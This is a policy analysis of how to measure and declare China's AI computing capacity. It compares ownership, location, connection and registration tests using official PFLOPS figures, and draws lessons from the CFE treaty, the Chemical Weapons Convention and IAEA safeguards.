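One argument for ignoring the distinction between state and private chips in China is that the government can direct private companies anyway. This assumes that officials can make a private company report its chips, share them or change what they are used for, and that capacity officials can direct in this way is equivalent to state-owned capacity. If both assumptions are true, Alibaba's chips belong to the national network as much as China Mobile's do.

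Chinese officials can put great pressure on a company without passing a new law, through the reviews, permits and licences that a large data centre needs. In an emergency, they could probably obtain the use of almost any commercial chip cluster in the country.

The NDRC's statement about the decisive role of market forces, which Zhang reported, is compatible with this. 中国证券报 reports that the remark was about building the network, and that the commission also wants stronger monitoring and "market-based scheduling". A government can leave investment and prices to companies and still keep the power to intervene. The statement is better evidence of how officials intend to run the network in ordinary times than of whether they could intervene. They expect buyers and sellers to agree on where most computing jobs run, so a private company with no spare capacity can normally keep its chips for itself.

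Remarks by two company leaders suggest that large private companies do not yet regard their chips as part of a common pool. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 that scheduling matters a great deal when compute is scarce, but he spoke mainly of using Tencent's own resources better. Fang Lei, who chairs the private computing provider 九章云极, argued that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, because they care most about the cost. Both have commercial reasons to prefer a market, so neither is a neutral source.

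The premise that power amounts to ownership is much weaker, because the government can have the power to give a company orders without routinely knowing what computing capacity the company has. Officials who want 5,000 chips from a private company first need to know that it has them, where they are and what they are used for. At a state-owned company, much of this information reaches the government without a special order. For example, the annual data survey collects computing capacity figures from central state-owned enterprises but not from private carmakers.

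State ownership also affects which companies receive instructions. The November 2026 plan for a single monitoring platform went to central state-owned enterprises but not to private companies. Officials could extend it to private companies, but that would take a further step.

The government could also learn what AI chips companies have by ordering every company to report them by a certain date, and most would probably comply. But a company with restricted foreign chips would have a reason to leave them out, and officials would need an independent record to catch the omission. Reports of energy use would help at a large site, but not with a few hundred chips in an office building. State-owned companies can also hide information from the government, but the state appoints their senior managers and can inspect their accounts without first deciding that something is wrong.

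Treating power over property as ownership would also make the ownership test useless. Many governments can take control of private property in a war or other emergency. If having that power made the property state-owned, every data centre in those countries would qualify, and the test would only show which country a site was in.

The argument is more persuasive about responsibility. A government that can compel companies to report could not reasonably excuse a gap in its declaration by saying that the missing chips were private. But it would first have to collect the information. China could probably get figures from the three operators within weeks if it told them to separate the chips they own from those they rent or connect. It would need a new reporting duty for ByteDance's internal clusters, and some way to check the answers.

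## How much compute each definition includes

Chinese officials publish national totals for two of the four tests, location and connection. They are best compared at the end of March 2026, because the National Data Administration released both figures together, with the national total and its numerical precision. CGTN (2026) reported from a government summit in Fuzhou that China then had 1.88 million PFLOPS (FP16) of intelligent compute. More than 80 per cent of this was in the eight national hubs. The national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 per cent according to officials.

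The industry ministry's total for the same date was almost identical, at 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The match only weakly confirms the total, because the two bodies probably use the same reported data. In its *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the National Data Administration attributed an earlier national total jointly to the NDRC, the industry ministry and itself.

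### Hubs and platform in March 2026

Some of the hubs' capacity must have been off the platform, even though the two percentages are close. At 80 per cent of the national total, the hubs held about 1.50 million PFLOPS, 130,000 more than the platform had connected in the whole country.

If the hubs held exactly 80 per cent, 0.38 million PFLOPS lay outside them, and 0.51 million lay outside the platform. Officials do not publish how much capacity was both in a hub and on the platform, but the totals set limits on it. Hub and platform capacity add up to 2.87 million PFLOPS, which is 0.99 million more than the country had, so at least 0.99 million must have been in both. At most 1.37 million could have been in both, because that was the platform's total capacity.

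The table's figures for the other groups are based on the same reasoning. They use a hub share of exactly 80 per cent, on the assumption that officials meant hub regions, not clusters. Dividing by 0.99 PFLOPS converts the figures to H100-equivalents.

| Group, end of March 2026 | Million PFLOPS (FP16) | Share of national total | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intelligent compute | 1.88 | 100% | 1.90 |
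| Location: in a hub | 1.50 | 80% | 1.52 |
| Connection: on the monitoring platform | 1.37 | 73% | 1.38 |
| In a hub and on the platform | 0.99 to 1.37 | 53% to 73% | 1.00 to 1.38 |
| In a hub, off the platform | 0.13 to 0.51 | 7% to 27% | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| On the platform, outside the hubs | 0 to 0.38 | 0% to 20% | 0 to 0.38 |
| Neither | 0 to 0.38 | 0% to 20% | 0 to 0.38 |
| Registration: filed with planners | No figure | No figure | No figure |
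| Ownership: state-owned chips | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Choosing a value in one range determines the values in the others. For example, if 1.20 million PFLOPS were both in a hub and on the platform, 0.30 million would be in a hub but off the platform, 0.17 million would be on the platform but outside the hubs, and 0.21 million would be neither in a hub nor on the platform.

Wang and Wu reported that the platform also covered some places outside the hubs, so not all of its capacity was inside them. The capacity that was neither in the hubs nor on the platform was therefore below 0.38 million PFLOPS, and the hub capacity off the platform was above 0.13 million. The published figures do not show by how much.

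Officials put the hubs' share at "more than" 80 per cent, and a higher share would narrow the ranges. At 85 per cent, at least 1.09 million PFLOPS would be in both groups and at most 0.28 million in neither. The minimum for hub capacity off the platform would rise to 0.23 million, because less of the capacity the platform missed could be outside the hubs. The maximum would stay at 0.51 million, which is all of that missed capacity.

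The last two rows are blank because no published total fits either test. The nearest thing to a national register is the industry ministry's census of computing resources. For the 2024 round, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) asked operators in Shanghai to list every centre with more than 100 standard racks, which is enough for about 200 H100s. The census runs through the China Computing Power Platform and is separate from project filings, so its results could not fill the registration row even if the ministry published them.

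The firmest figure for state-owned compute is China Telecom's own capacity, which was about 3 per cent of the national total in June 2026. This is only a minimum for the state-owned share.

### A falling share since March

The national total had reached 2.45 million PFLOPS (FP16) by the end of July 2026, according to a National Data Administration briefing reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). The platform monitored 1.45 million of these, or 59 per cent. Since March, its coverage had grown by 80,000 PFLOPS, while the national total had grown by 570,000, about seven times as much.

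Other percentages for the summer are higher, mainly because they combine figures from different dates. In late August 第一财经 reported 1.45 million PFLOPS, which is 66 per cent of the industry ministry's June total of 2,185 EFLOPS, but the country's compute had grown since June. Xinhua's figure of about 70 per cent for July is most likely based on the March count. In September 人民日报客户端 reported that the platform monitored "over 60 per cent" of the country's compute, slightly more than the share calculated from the Administration's own numbers.

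A small difference between the two official series might explain this last gap. The ministry's total rose from 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June to 2,592 at the end of September. If it grew steadily, it was about 2,320 at the end of July, 130 less than the Administration's figure. Either builders finished an unusual amount of capacity in July, or the two bodies had begun to count slightly differently. The platform's share of the ministry's estimated July total would be about 62 per cent. If the platform still covered 1.45 million PFLOPS at the end of September, its share had fallen to 56 per cent.

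The July location figure also covers a larger area. The Administration said the eight hubs *and the three computing-electricity coordination zones* held more than 85 per cent of the total. That is at least 2.08 million PFLOPS, or 0.63 million more than the platform monitored nationwide. At least 640,000 H100-equivalents in the hubs and zones were therefore outside the national monitoring system.

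Most of the apparent increase from 80 to 85 per cent may come from adding the zones rather than from growth in the eight hubs' share. Xinjiang's target for the end of 2026 and the estimated maximum for Qinghai add up to about 84,000 PFLOPS, or 3 per cent of the July total. Subtracting them would leave the hubs with about 82 per cent, and subtracting Heilongjiang's capacity would reduce that further.

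### Why one hub figure looks far too small

An older official figure seems to contradict this. *“东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成* (王云杉, 2025) reported that the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of compute at the end of March 2025, and that 80.8 per cent of it, or about 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent compute. The industry ministry put the national total for intelligent compute at 788 EFLOPS three months later, according to 环球网. On these numbers, the hubs had 22 per cent of China's intelligent compute in 2025, compared with 80 per cent in 2026.

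The three-month gap between the figures explains almost none of the difference. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives a national total of 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. Using that total would raise the hub share only to 23 per cent.

Growth over the following year cannot explain it either. Between March 2025 and March 2026, China added about 1,134 EFLOPS. Even if the hubs had started with 174 EFLOPS and received all of that growth, they would have held only about 70 per cent of the new total, not 80 per cent. In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration, Liu Liehong, said only that the hubs accounted for over 60 per cent of new computing capacity, according to China Daily (2025).

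A narrower definition of the hubs is unlikely to explain any of the gap. If the 215.5 EFLOPS covered only the ten clusters, it would leave out Beijing, most of Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The previous figure in the series comes from 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, the report of the national data survey, which gives the hubs 175 of the country's 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, or 62.5 per cent. The clusters alone are unlikely to have held that much, because so many older data centres were in the big eastern cities.

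The 22 per cent most likely comes from dividing a figure at 32-bit precision (FP32) by one at 16-bit precision (FP16). The National Data Administration labelled the same 280 EFLOPS as FP32. The 215.5 EFLOPS probably continues that series, since it follows the 175 EFLOPS by only three months. The 788 EFLOPS is almost certainly at FP16. The ministry's total for June 2026 is at FP16 and was 177 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025.

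The data survey put China's intelligent compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725.3 EFLOPS for the same year, as 谷业凯 reported. That is about eight times the survey's figure.

The ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance depends on the chip, so no fixed factor converts one to the other. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second in FP16, using its circuits for AI work, as in ordinary FP32. For the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, the ratio is about 3.4. A national average of eight is plausible for a mix of such chips, but it would change with the mix.

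But precision does not explain the 80.8 per cent. At the end of 2024, the whole country had 90 EFLOPS of intelligent compute on the FP32 scale, and over the next three months the hubs' total compute grew by 40.5 EFLOPS. Even if all 90 had been in the hubs and all the growth had been intelligent compute, the hubs would have had 130.5 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, or 61 per cent of their total.

The article may have attached the percentage to the wrong total. Its text clearly states that 80.8 per cent of the hubs' compute was intelligent, but its headline could mean that the hubs held more than 80 per cent of *China's* intelligent compute. That reading fits the other numbers better and would match what officials said a year later. If that reading is right, the hubs' share of China's intelligent compute was about the same in both years.

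People's Posts and Telecommunications News probably mixed the scales in another way, by combining an FP32 percentage with an FP16 amount. It gives the 748 EFLOPS as 35 per cent of China's total compute, which would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS, but the official FP32 total three months earlier was 280 EFLOPS. The 35 per cent is close to the 32 per cent that the data survey found on the FP32 scale.

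Totals can also differ because analysts count different equipment. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) puts national capacity in 2023 at 230 EFLOPS when it counts computing infrastructure, such as data centres, and at 435 EFLOPS when it counts equipment, using six years of server shipments. Shipments include servers in offices and small rooms that a count of data centres may miss, but they can also include machines that owners have since scrapped.

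Provincial figures often don't state a numerical precision either. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 figure, and that over 90 per cent of it was intelligent computing. The 2024 figure must have been a little over 50 EFLOPS. If that was on the same scale as the national survey's 175 EFLOPS for all eight hubs, Guizhou alone would have had almost 30 per cent of hub capacity. The province was more likely using FP16, at least for its AI chips. An analyst adding up provincial figures would have to establish the precision of each one.

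### Independent counts

Independent estimates provide some check on the official total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, mostly from chips acquired by the end of 2025. In this estimate, legally imported chips account for about 460,000, smuggled chips for 452,000 and Chinese-made chips for 904,000.

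The official total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision, but this hardly affects the comparison because the main chips it counts and the H100 all run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The match is this close partly by luck, because ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for smuggled chips alone runs from 193,500 to 1.345 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is still good evidence that the recent official totals are given at FP16, since an error as large as the one in the 2025 hub share would have stood out.

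ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese users have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries, which the national total does not appear to include. This is more than two and a half times the most compute that could have been outside both groups in March.

Growth since March is harder to reconcile with the chip count. The official total rose by 710 EFLOPS in the six months to September 2026, or about 717,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly four-fifths of all the Chinese-made capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese production may have increased sharply, and companies may have imported more chips. Officials may also have found machines that were already running, as the industry ministry's platform extended its monitoring to more provinces. 林 reported that the platform had made it possible to establish how much compute the country has. Counting machines that were already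 running would raise the total without adding capacity, and the published figures do not separate them from newly installed ones.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Comparing compute figures for a single city depends heavily on matching their dates. 廉 (2026) reported in June that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of compute, 96 per cent of which was intelligent compute. The article does not state the precision. If the figure is for FP16, the intelligent compute would be 120,000 PFLOPS, or about 121,000 H100-equivalents.

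Huawei has a site in Horinger, the cluster on Hohhot's territory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centres, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts for its computing equipment (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026, updated in November). Compared directly with the city's figure, that would be two-thirds of all the intelligent compute in Hohhot.

But much of Huawei's capacity is newer than the city's figure. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 19,000 H100-equivalents from June 2025, 41,000 from May 2026, and 81,000 from August, when another building began operating. 廉 presents the 125,000 PFLOPS as an achievement of the 2021–2025 plan period, so it probably describes the end of 2025. Huawei's share would then have been about 16 per cent. If the city had updated its figure just before the article appeared, the share would have been about 34 per cent.

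Other companies would have to supply the rest. 廉 names several, including Volcano Engine, the computing-services company 并行科技 and the chip designer Enflame. Volcano Engine and 并行科技 are among the owners of clusters with at least 10,000 chips. Hohhot's total is therefore plausible, though a study of one site cannot confirm it.

An analyst who overlooked numerical precision could get even this comparison wrong. Epoch AI also gives the site's capacity as 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision, or 160,000 PFLOPS, which would make one Huawei site appear to have more compute than the whole city. At 16-bit precision, the site has about 80,000 PFLOPS.

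Epoch AI's estimate is only partly independent of Chinese officials. Epoch's analysts use satellite images to see which buildings are complete and whether the fans in the cooling towers are turning. They estimate power from the cooling equipment, and computing capacity from the chips Huawei probably installed. They then multiply that capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents. To judge when the next building would open, the analysts also used a local government notice of a completion filing, which satellites could not show.

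Hohhot aims for more than 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026, much more than its reported capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have about 104,000 H100-equivalents there by late December, which would supply roughly a quarter of the target. To meet the target, other companies would need to supply about 300,000 PFLOPS, well over twice what the whole city reported in June. An estimate of China's capacity should leave the target out until evidence shows that the chips are running.

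### Counting the same chips twice

Adding official totals together may count some capacity twice, even if each total is correct. Shanghai recruits suppliers for both of its platforms through one notice, so a company with 2,000 H100s could have its capacity reported to the National Data Administration through one platform and to the industry ministry through the other. Each central body would correctly count about 2,000 PFLOPS, but the sum of their totals would include about 4,000 PFLOPS for that company.

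One platform can also count the same machines twice if both a province and a cloud company report them. The cloud businesses of China Telecom and China Mobile joined the national monitoring platform in August 2026. The two companies reported a combined total of more than 230 EFLOPS, but the platform's figure had risen by only 80 EFLOPS since March. Its managers evidently did not just add the companies' totals to the existing count. They may have removed duplicates, or they may not yet have included the new members' capacity.

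The 1.37 million PFLOPS from March could contain older duplicates. If 5 per cent were duplicates, the platform would have covered 1.30 million PFLOPS, or 69 per cent of the national total, and the minimum hub capacity outside the platform would rise from 0.13 to 0.20 million PFLOPS. Small errors in the platform's total therefore greatly change estimates of the capacity outside it.

Some machines also fit more than one official category. Li Bin, an executive at Sugon, which made the Zhengzhou supercomputer, told the People's Daily app that the machine combines high-precision scientific computing with low-precision AI computing. A statistician could reasonably list it as either supercomputing or intelligent compute. If two offices counted it under different categories, China's total compute would include it twice.

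The national node could remove many duplicates by comparing the compute identifiers it receives from regional nodes under the interconnection construction plan. But this would not reveal whether two virtual machines with different identifiers run on the same chip, which can happen.

### Capacity on paper and usable capacity

Every figure in the March table is nominal, meaning it is the sum of the chips' maximum speeds. Usable capacity is smaller, by an amount that depends on who wants to use it and for what.

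For a customer of the national network, the relevant amount is the compute that the platform can schedule. At the end of 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, according to CCPIT. That was about 7 per cent of the country's intelligent compute, or 111,000 H100-equivalents. The platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by March, so counting monitored capacity under the connection test gives a total about twelve times as large as counting only schedulable capacity.

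The facility counts also suggest that the platform mainly monitors large sites. The Jiangsu provincial government counted 284 working data centres, a quarter as many as the platform monitored nationwide, but Jiangsu had only about 4 per cent of China's intelligent compute. The platform can therefore cover most of the country's capacity while missing many smaller data centres.

Scattered chips are less useful for training a large general model than the same number in one cluster, and CAICT considers clusters of 10,000 chips necessary for this training. According to CCPIT, China had 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025. If each had contained 10,000 H100s, they would have supplied 416 EFLOPS, about a quarter of the national total. Some clusters are probably much larger and many use weaker chips, so this is only a rough estimate of the capacity suited to the biggest training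 runs.

Better links could make some of the scattered capacity more useful. Fang Lei of 九章云极 told 中国证券报 (2026) that with fast dedicated networks, a company building a foundation model can buy compute from two suppliers and use their sites together. Fang sells computing capacity, so has a reason to be optimistic.

A total in H100-equivalents understates how useful H20 chips are for running finished models for customers, even if it is a fair measure of their value for training. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 performs relatively few operations per second. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, which matters greatly when running a finished model, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be more useful than an H100 for that work.

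The compute of Chinese-made chips may instead be overstated. ChinaTalk doubts that all of them perform as well in practice as their specifications indicate, and its count does not subtract chips that have burned out. Official totals probably rely on specifications too, as Xiamen's reporting form does.

Compute can also be underused in one place while it is scarce in another. When the National Data Administration released the disputed hub figures in 2025, 王云杉 reported that some suppliers had spare compute while others did not have enough, and that smaller customers struggled to get access. Tencent's Tang Daosheng told 中国证券报 a year later that the company had never really had enough compute. A half-used local-government centre and a fully used Tencent cluster count equally in the national total if their chips have the same maximum speed.

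## How existing treaties decide what must be declared

Arms-control negotiators have already faced many of the choices that a compute declaration would raise. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted weapons according to where they were. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers weapons that a state owns, possesses or has on its territory, and nuclear safeguards depend largely on the quantity of material. Governments have also tested the limits of such rules. In 1989 and 1990, for example, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons out of the area that the conventional forces treaty would cover.

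### Weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (the CFE treaty) in November 1990 to make a surprise attack or large offensive in Europe much harder. The treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and allowed each alliance up to 20,000 tanks.

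A weapon counted if it met a definition and was inside the treaty's "area of application". Roughly, a tracked fighting vehicle was a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. The area ran from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. In the Soviet Union, it covered everything west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea.

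The parties drew this line together, and none of them could move it alone, whereas Beijing can change its list of hubs by itself. In 1996 they adjusted the treaty's internal zones by taking one Ukrainian district and several Russian ones out of the "flank zone", which had its own limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022).

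There were seven exceptions, including weapons still in production, museum pieces and weapons used only for research and development. A state could use an exception only if this matched its normal practices. An American legal commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, gives the example of a state that has kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then claims the exception for 500. A similar condition would help if an AI company suddenly reclassified most of its chips as experimental.

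A declaration can cover weapons that the treaty does not limit. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each party told the others every year the coordinates of its units and what they held. It also had to report some weapons that the treaty did not limit. These included weapons outside its regular forces if they had "potential military significance", and weapons in research and development, for which it gave totals.

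### How Soviet weapons left the count

The Soviet Union reduced its count through both the location of its weapons and the names of its forces. The first row of the table comes from the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) and covers January 1989 to the day of signature. The other rows come from the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) and cover weapons that stayed west of the Urals.

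| Soviet weapons | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| In coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| In naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| In Strategic Rocket Forces | None | 1,701 | None |

The moves took 57,300 weapons out of the area. They broke no commitment, but Moscow would otherwise have had to destroy most of these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. The Soviet government gave other reasons for the moves, including its withdrawal from Eastern Europe. Some of the equipment would have needed a new location anyway, and 8,000 of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union.

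American officials at first suspected that the Soviet data left out 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. By January 1991, US intelligence put the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000, according to a history of the treaty from the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had evidently reported most of the moves accurately, and outsiders could check them because thousands of tanks are hard to hide.

The reassignments caused a longer dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the Soviet High Command transferred three army divisions to naval forces and set up new coastal defence forces. The tanks stayed inside the treaty area, but Moscow argued that the treaty did not apply to naval units. It also classed the rocket forces' vehicles as internal security equipment, which one of the seven exceptions covered.

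The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet naval argument, and the treaty's text supports them. The counting rule covers all tanks in the area apart from the listed exceptions, which do not include naval infantry. The Soviet position had some basis, since the parties had exempted land-based naval aircraft in a separate declaration. But the parties would not have needed that exemption if naval ownership had already put a weapon outside the treaty.

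### The settlement of June 1991

The United States refused to ratify the treaty until the two sides resolved the dispute. In June 1991 the Soviet government made a legally binding statement that let it keep the weapons in its naval units but required it to cut the same number elsewhere. The cuts came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles stayed outside the treaty's limits, under a separate cap.

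The statement also established that land-based weapons in the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a text expressly exempted them. The American commentary on the settlement, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, calls this in many ways the most important provision. The provision closed the loophole for the future without requiring either side to admit it had misread the treaty.

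The settlement did less about the weapons beyond the Urals. Moscow made a political pledge to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the withdrawn weapons in ready-made sets for military formations. Russia did not finish destroying or converting the tanks until about a dozen years after the pledge. The parties had easily countered the renaming of units with one sentence, but they could not count the weapons beyond the Urals without changing the area the treaty covered.

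The settlement allowed the Soviet Union to remove 753 armoured personnel carriers from the count by converting them into "look-alikes", which the treaty did not limit. The conversion essentially meant removing the seats from one side and welding in ammunition racks. A rule that defined AI chips by their performance would encourage similar redesigns. Nvidia has already made the weaker H20 for the Chinese market.

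The comparison with chips is weakest on distance. Moving a tank beyond the Urals made it less useful for a surprise attack on Western Europe, so the boundary served the treaty's purpose even when a state exploited it. Moving an AI chip reduces its usefulness much less. The machines at Yiwu in Xinjiang train models for a carmaker about 2,000 kilometres away, and they could keep doing so if they were moved outside a declared area.

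Chips are also more numerous and easier to move. The Soviet Union declared about 64,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in the treaty area when it signed. China's intelligent compute in September 2026 was equal to about 2.6 million H100s, roughly forty times that number, and one person can carry an H100. The CFE negotiators set no regional limits for aircraft because aircraft moved too easily for such limits to be practical, and that reasoning applies at least as strongly to chips.

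### Chemical weapons at home and abroad

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a worldwide ban on these weapons. A state must declare, within 30 days of joining, any chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. It must give their precise location and a detailed inventory.

A state must declare a chemical weapon if it owns the weapon or if the weapon is on its territory, so it must still declare a shell that it sells to a private company at home or stores abroad. The clause sets no minimum quantity, although a state may leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

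Applied to chips, this wording would cover every AI chip in China, whatever its owner, location or connection. But China would not have to declare chips that a Chinese company rents in another country, because they are on foreign territory and the Chinese state does not own them. The foreign computing capacity that Chinese users access remotely, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1 million H100-equivalents, would appear only in the host countries' declarations, and only if those countries had joined the agreement.

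### Chemical plants

The convention has different rules for industry, because many chemicals that could go into weapons also have peaceful uses. It lists the most sensitive chemicals in three schedules and generally requires a plant to report once it handles more than a set amount. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these annual thresholds for Schedule 2:

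| Schedule 2 chemicals | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

A plant that processes 5 tonnes of a part B chemical must therefore appear in a declaration but does not face routine inspection. For Schedule 3 chemicals and many unscheduled organic chemicals, the inspection threshold is 200 tonnes a year, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

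The state's duty to declare a plant does not depend on who owns or operates it, although the form names the owner or operator. A site must be declared if one of its plants passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to pass it in the next year, so a company cannot avoid a declaration by stopping production just before it is due. An equivalent rule for chips would still cover a data centre that disconnected from a platform for a week.

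The convention also defines what a site is:

- A *unit* is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A *plant* is a relatively self-contained building or area with one or more units.
- A *plant site* is one or more plants under one operational control, together with shared services such as offices, laboratories and utilities.

The nearest equivalents for computing would be a chip cluster, a data hall and a campus. But "one operational control" is hard to apply to some campuses. If China Telecom owns a building and a private AI company runs its own chips in one hall, each company controls part of the same place. A compute agreement would have to specify whether those parts count as one site.

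The choice of level affects what falls below the threshold. On the most natural reading, the convention measures each *plant* separately. A site with three plants that each used 60 kilograms of an ordinary part A chemical would not have to declare them, even though together they used 180 kilograms. If a compute agreement copied this wording with a threshold of 5,000 chips per hall, a company could put 20,000 chips in five halls of 4,000 and report none of them.

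The convention defines capacity more exactly than most Chinese compute statistics do. A plant's production capacity is its maximum output demonstrated in test runs or, if that figure is unavailable, its calculated design output. Xiamen's form for data centres has no field for the numerical precision at which computing capacity is measured.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits what other governments learn about a company. On request, they can get a declared Schedule 2 site's name and address, its main activities and the chemicals it handles. This provision does not entitle them to the site's production capacity or the amounts it produces. AI companies would probably want similar protection for the size of their chip clusters, but other states would need to know that size.

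Data centres also differ from chemical plants because they make no physical product. A Schedule 2 threshold refers to a particular substance, which inspectors can sample and weigh, but an AI chip can run a weather forecast and then train a language model with no change to the hardware. States report imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals, whereas the results of a computing job can cross a border as data.

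### Nuclear facilities and the effective kilogram

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that states do not use peaceful nuclear activities for military purposes. The system it developed in the 1960s covered particular materials and facilities (NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). Uranium came under safeguards if, for example, a state received it through an IAEA project or chose to submit it, but the state could have other uranium that no agreement covered. A declaration limited to China's national network would have a similar weakness, because it would leave out any computing in the country that was not part of the network.

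The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It does not require this of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include China.

The IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, known as INFCIRC/153, defines a *facility* partly by type and partly by quantity. Reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and several other installations count as facilities by type. Any other location is a facility if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. A place that customarily uses that amount or less, such as a small university laboratory, is a *location outside facilities*.

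An effective kilogram adjusts the weight of nuclear material for its type. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium, the adjustment depends on enrichment, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. If the enrichment is at least 1 per cent, the agreement multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so one kilogram of uranium enriched to 20 per cent counts as 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, effective kilograms.

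| Material | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5 per cent or less) | 20 tonnes |

The H100-equivalent similarly converts different types of chips into one number. But the weights for nuclear material are written into the agreement itself, so two states with the same stock get the same total. A compute agreement would also need to specify the numerical precision used to compare chips. Even then, one number might not suit both training and running models, as the H20 shows.

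A laboratory with less than one effective kilogram of nuclear material is still under safeguards. The state must report the material but can give less information about the laboratory itself. A compute agreement could use a threshold in the same way, requiring full details for large sites and only a count for small ones.

The 1960s system allows small quantities to be exempted, but caps the total for each state at 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, adjusted for enrichment, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A state therefore cannot exempt a large stock by dividing it among many laboratories. Similarly, a national cap on exempt chips would cover a company that puts 500 chips in each of forty buildings, which a threshold for each building would miss.

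### When the state draws the boundary

These rules still depended on states to declare their facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA's annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widened what states report, to the review that followed this discovery.

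Under the protocol, a state reports on buildings as well as nuclear material. The version for European Union states, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others, requires a map of each site and a general description of every building on it, including its use. A state must therefore declare an office or workshop next to a reactor even if it has never held uranium. States must also report some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, if they fund, authorise or control it. Their duty to report private research is weaker, so a form of the ownership test still applies to research.

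The state itself draws the boundary of each site. If a reactor and a large workshop stand on opposite sides of a road, the state might end the site at the road and describe only the reactor's side. Its declaration would be complete for that site, even if the workshop was the building inspectors most wanted to know about.

The state proposes the boundary, but the protocol limits its choice. The boundary must include nearby installations that provide essential services to the facility, such as waste treatment. The IAEA can also ask about places outside the boundary that it thinks may be functionally related to the site.

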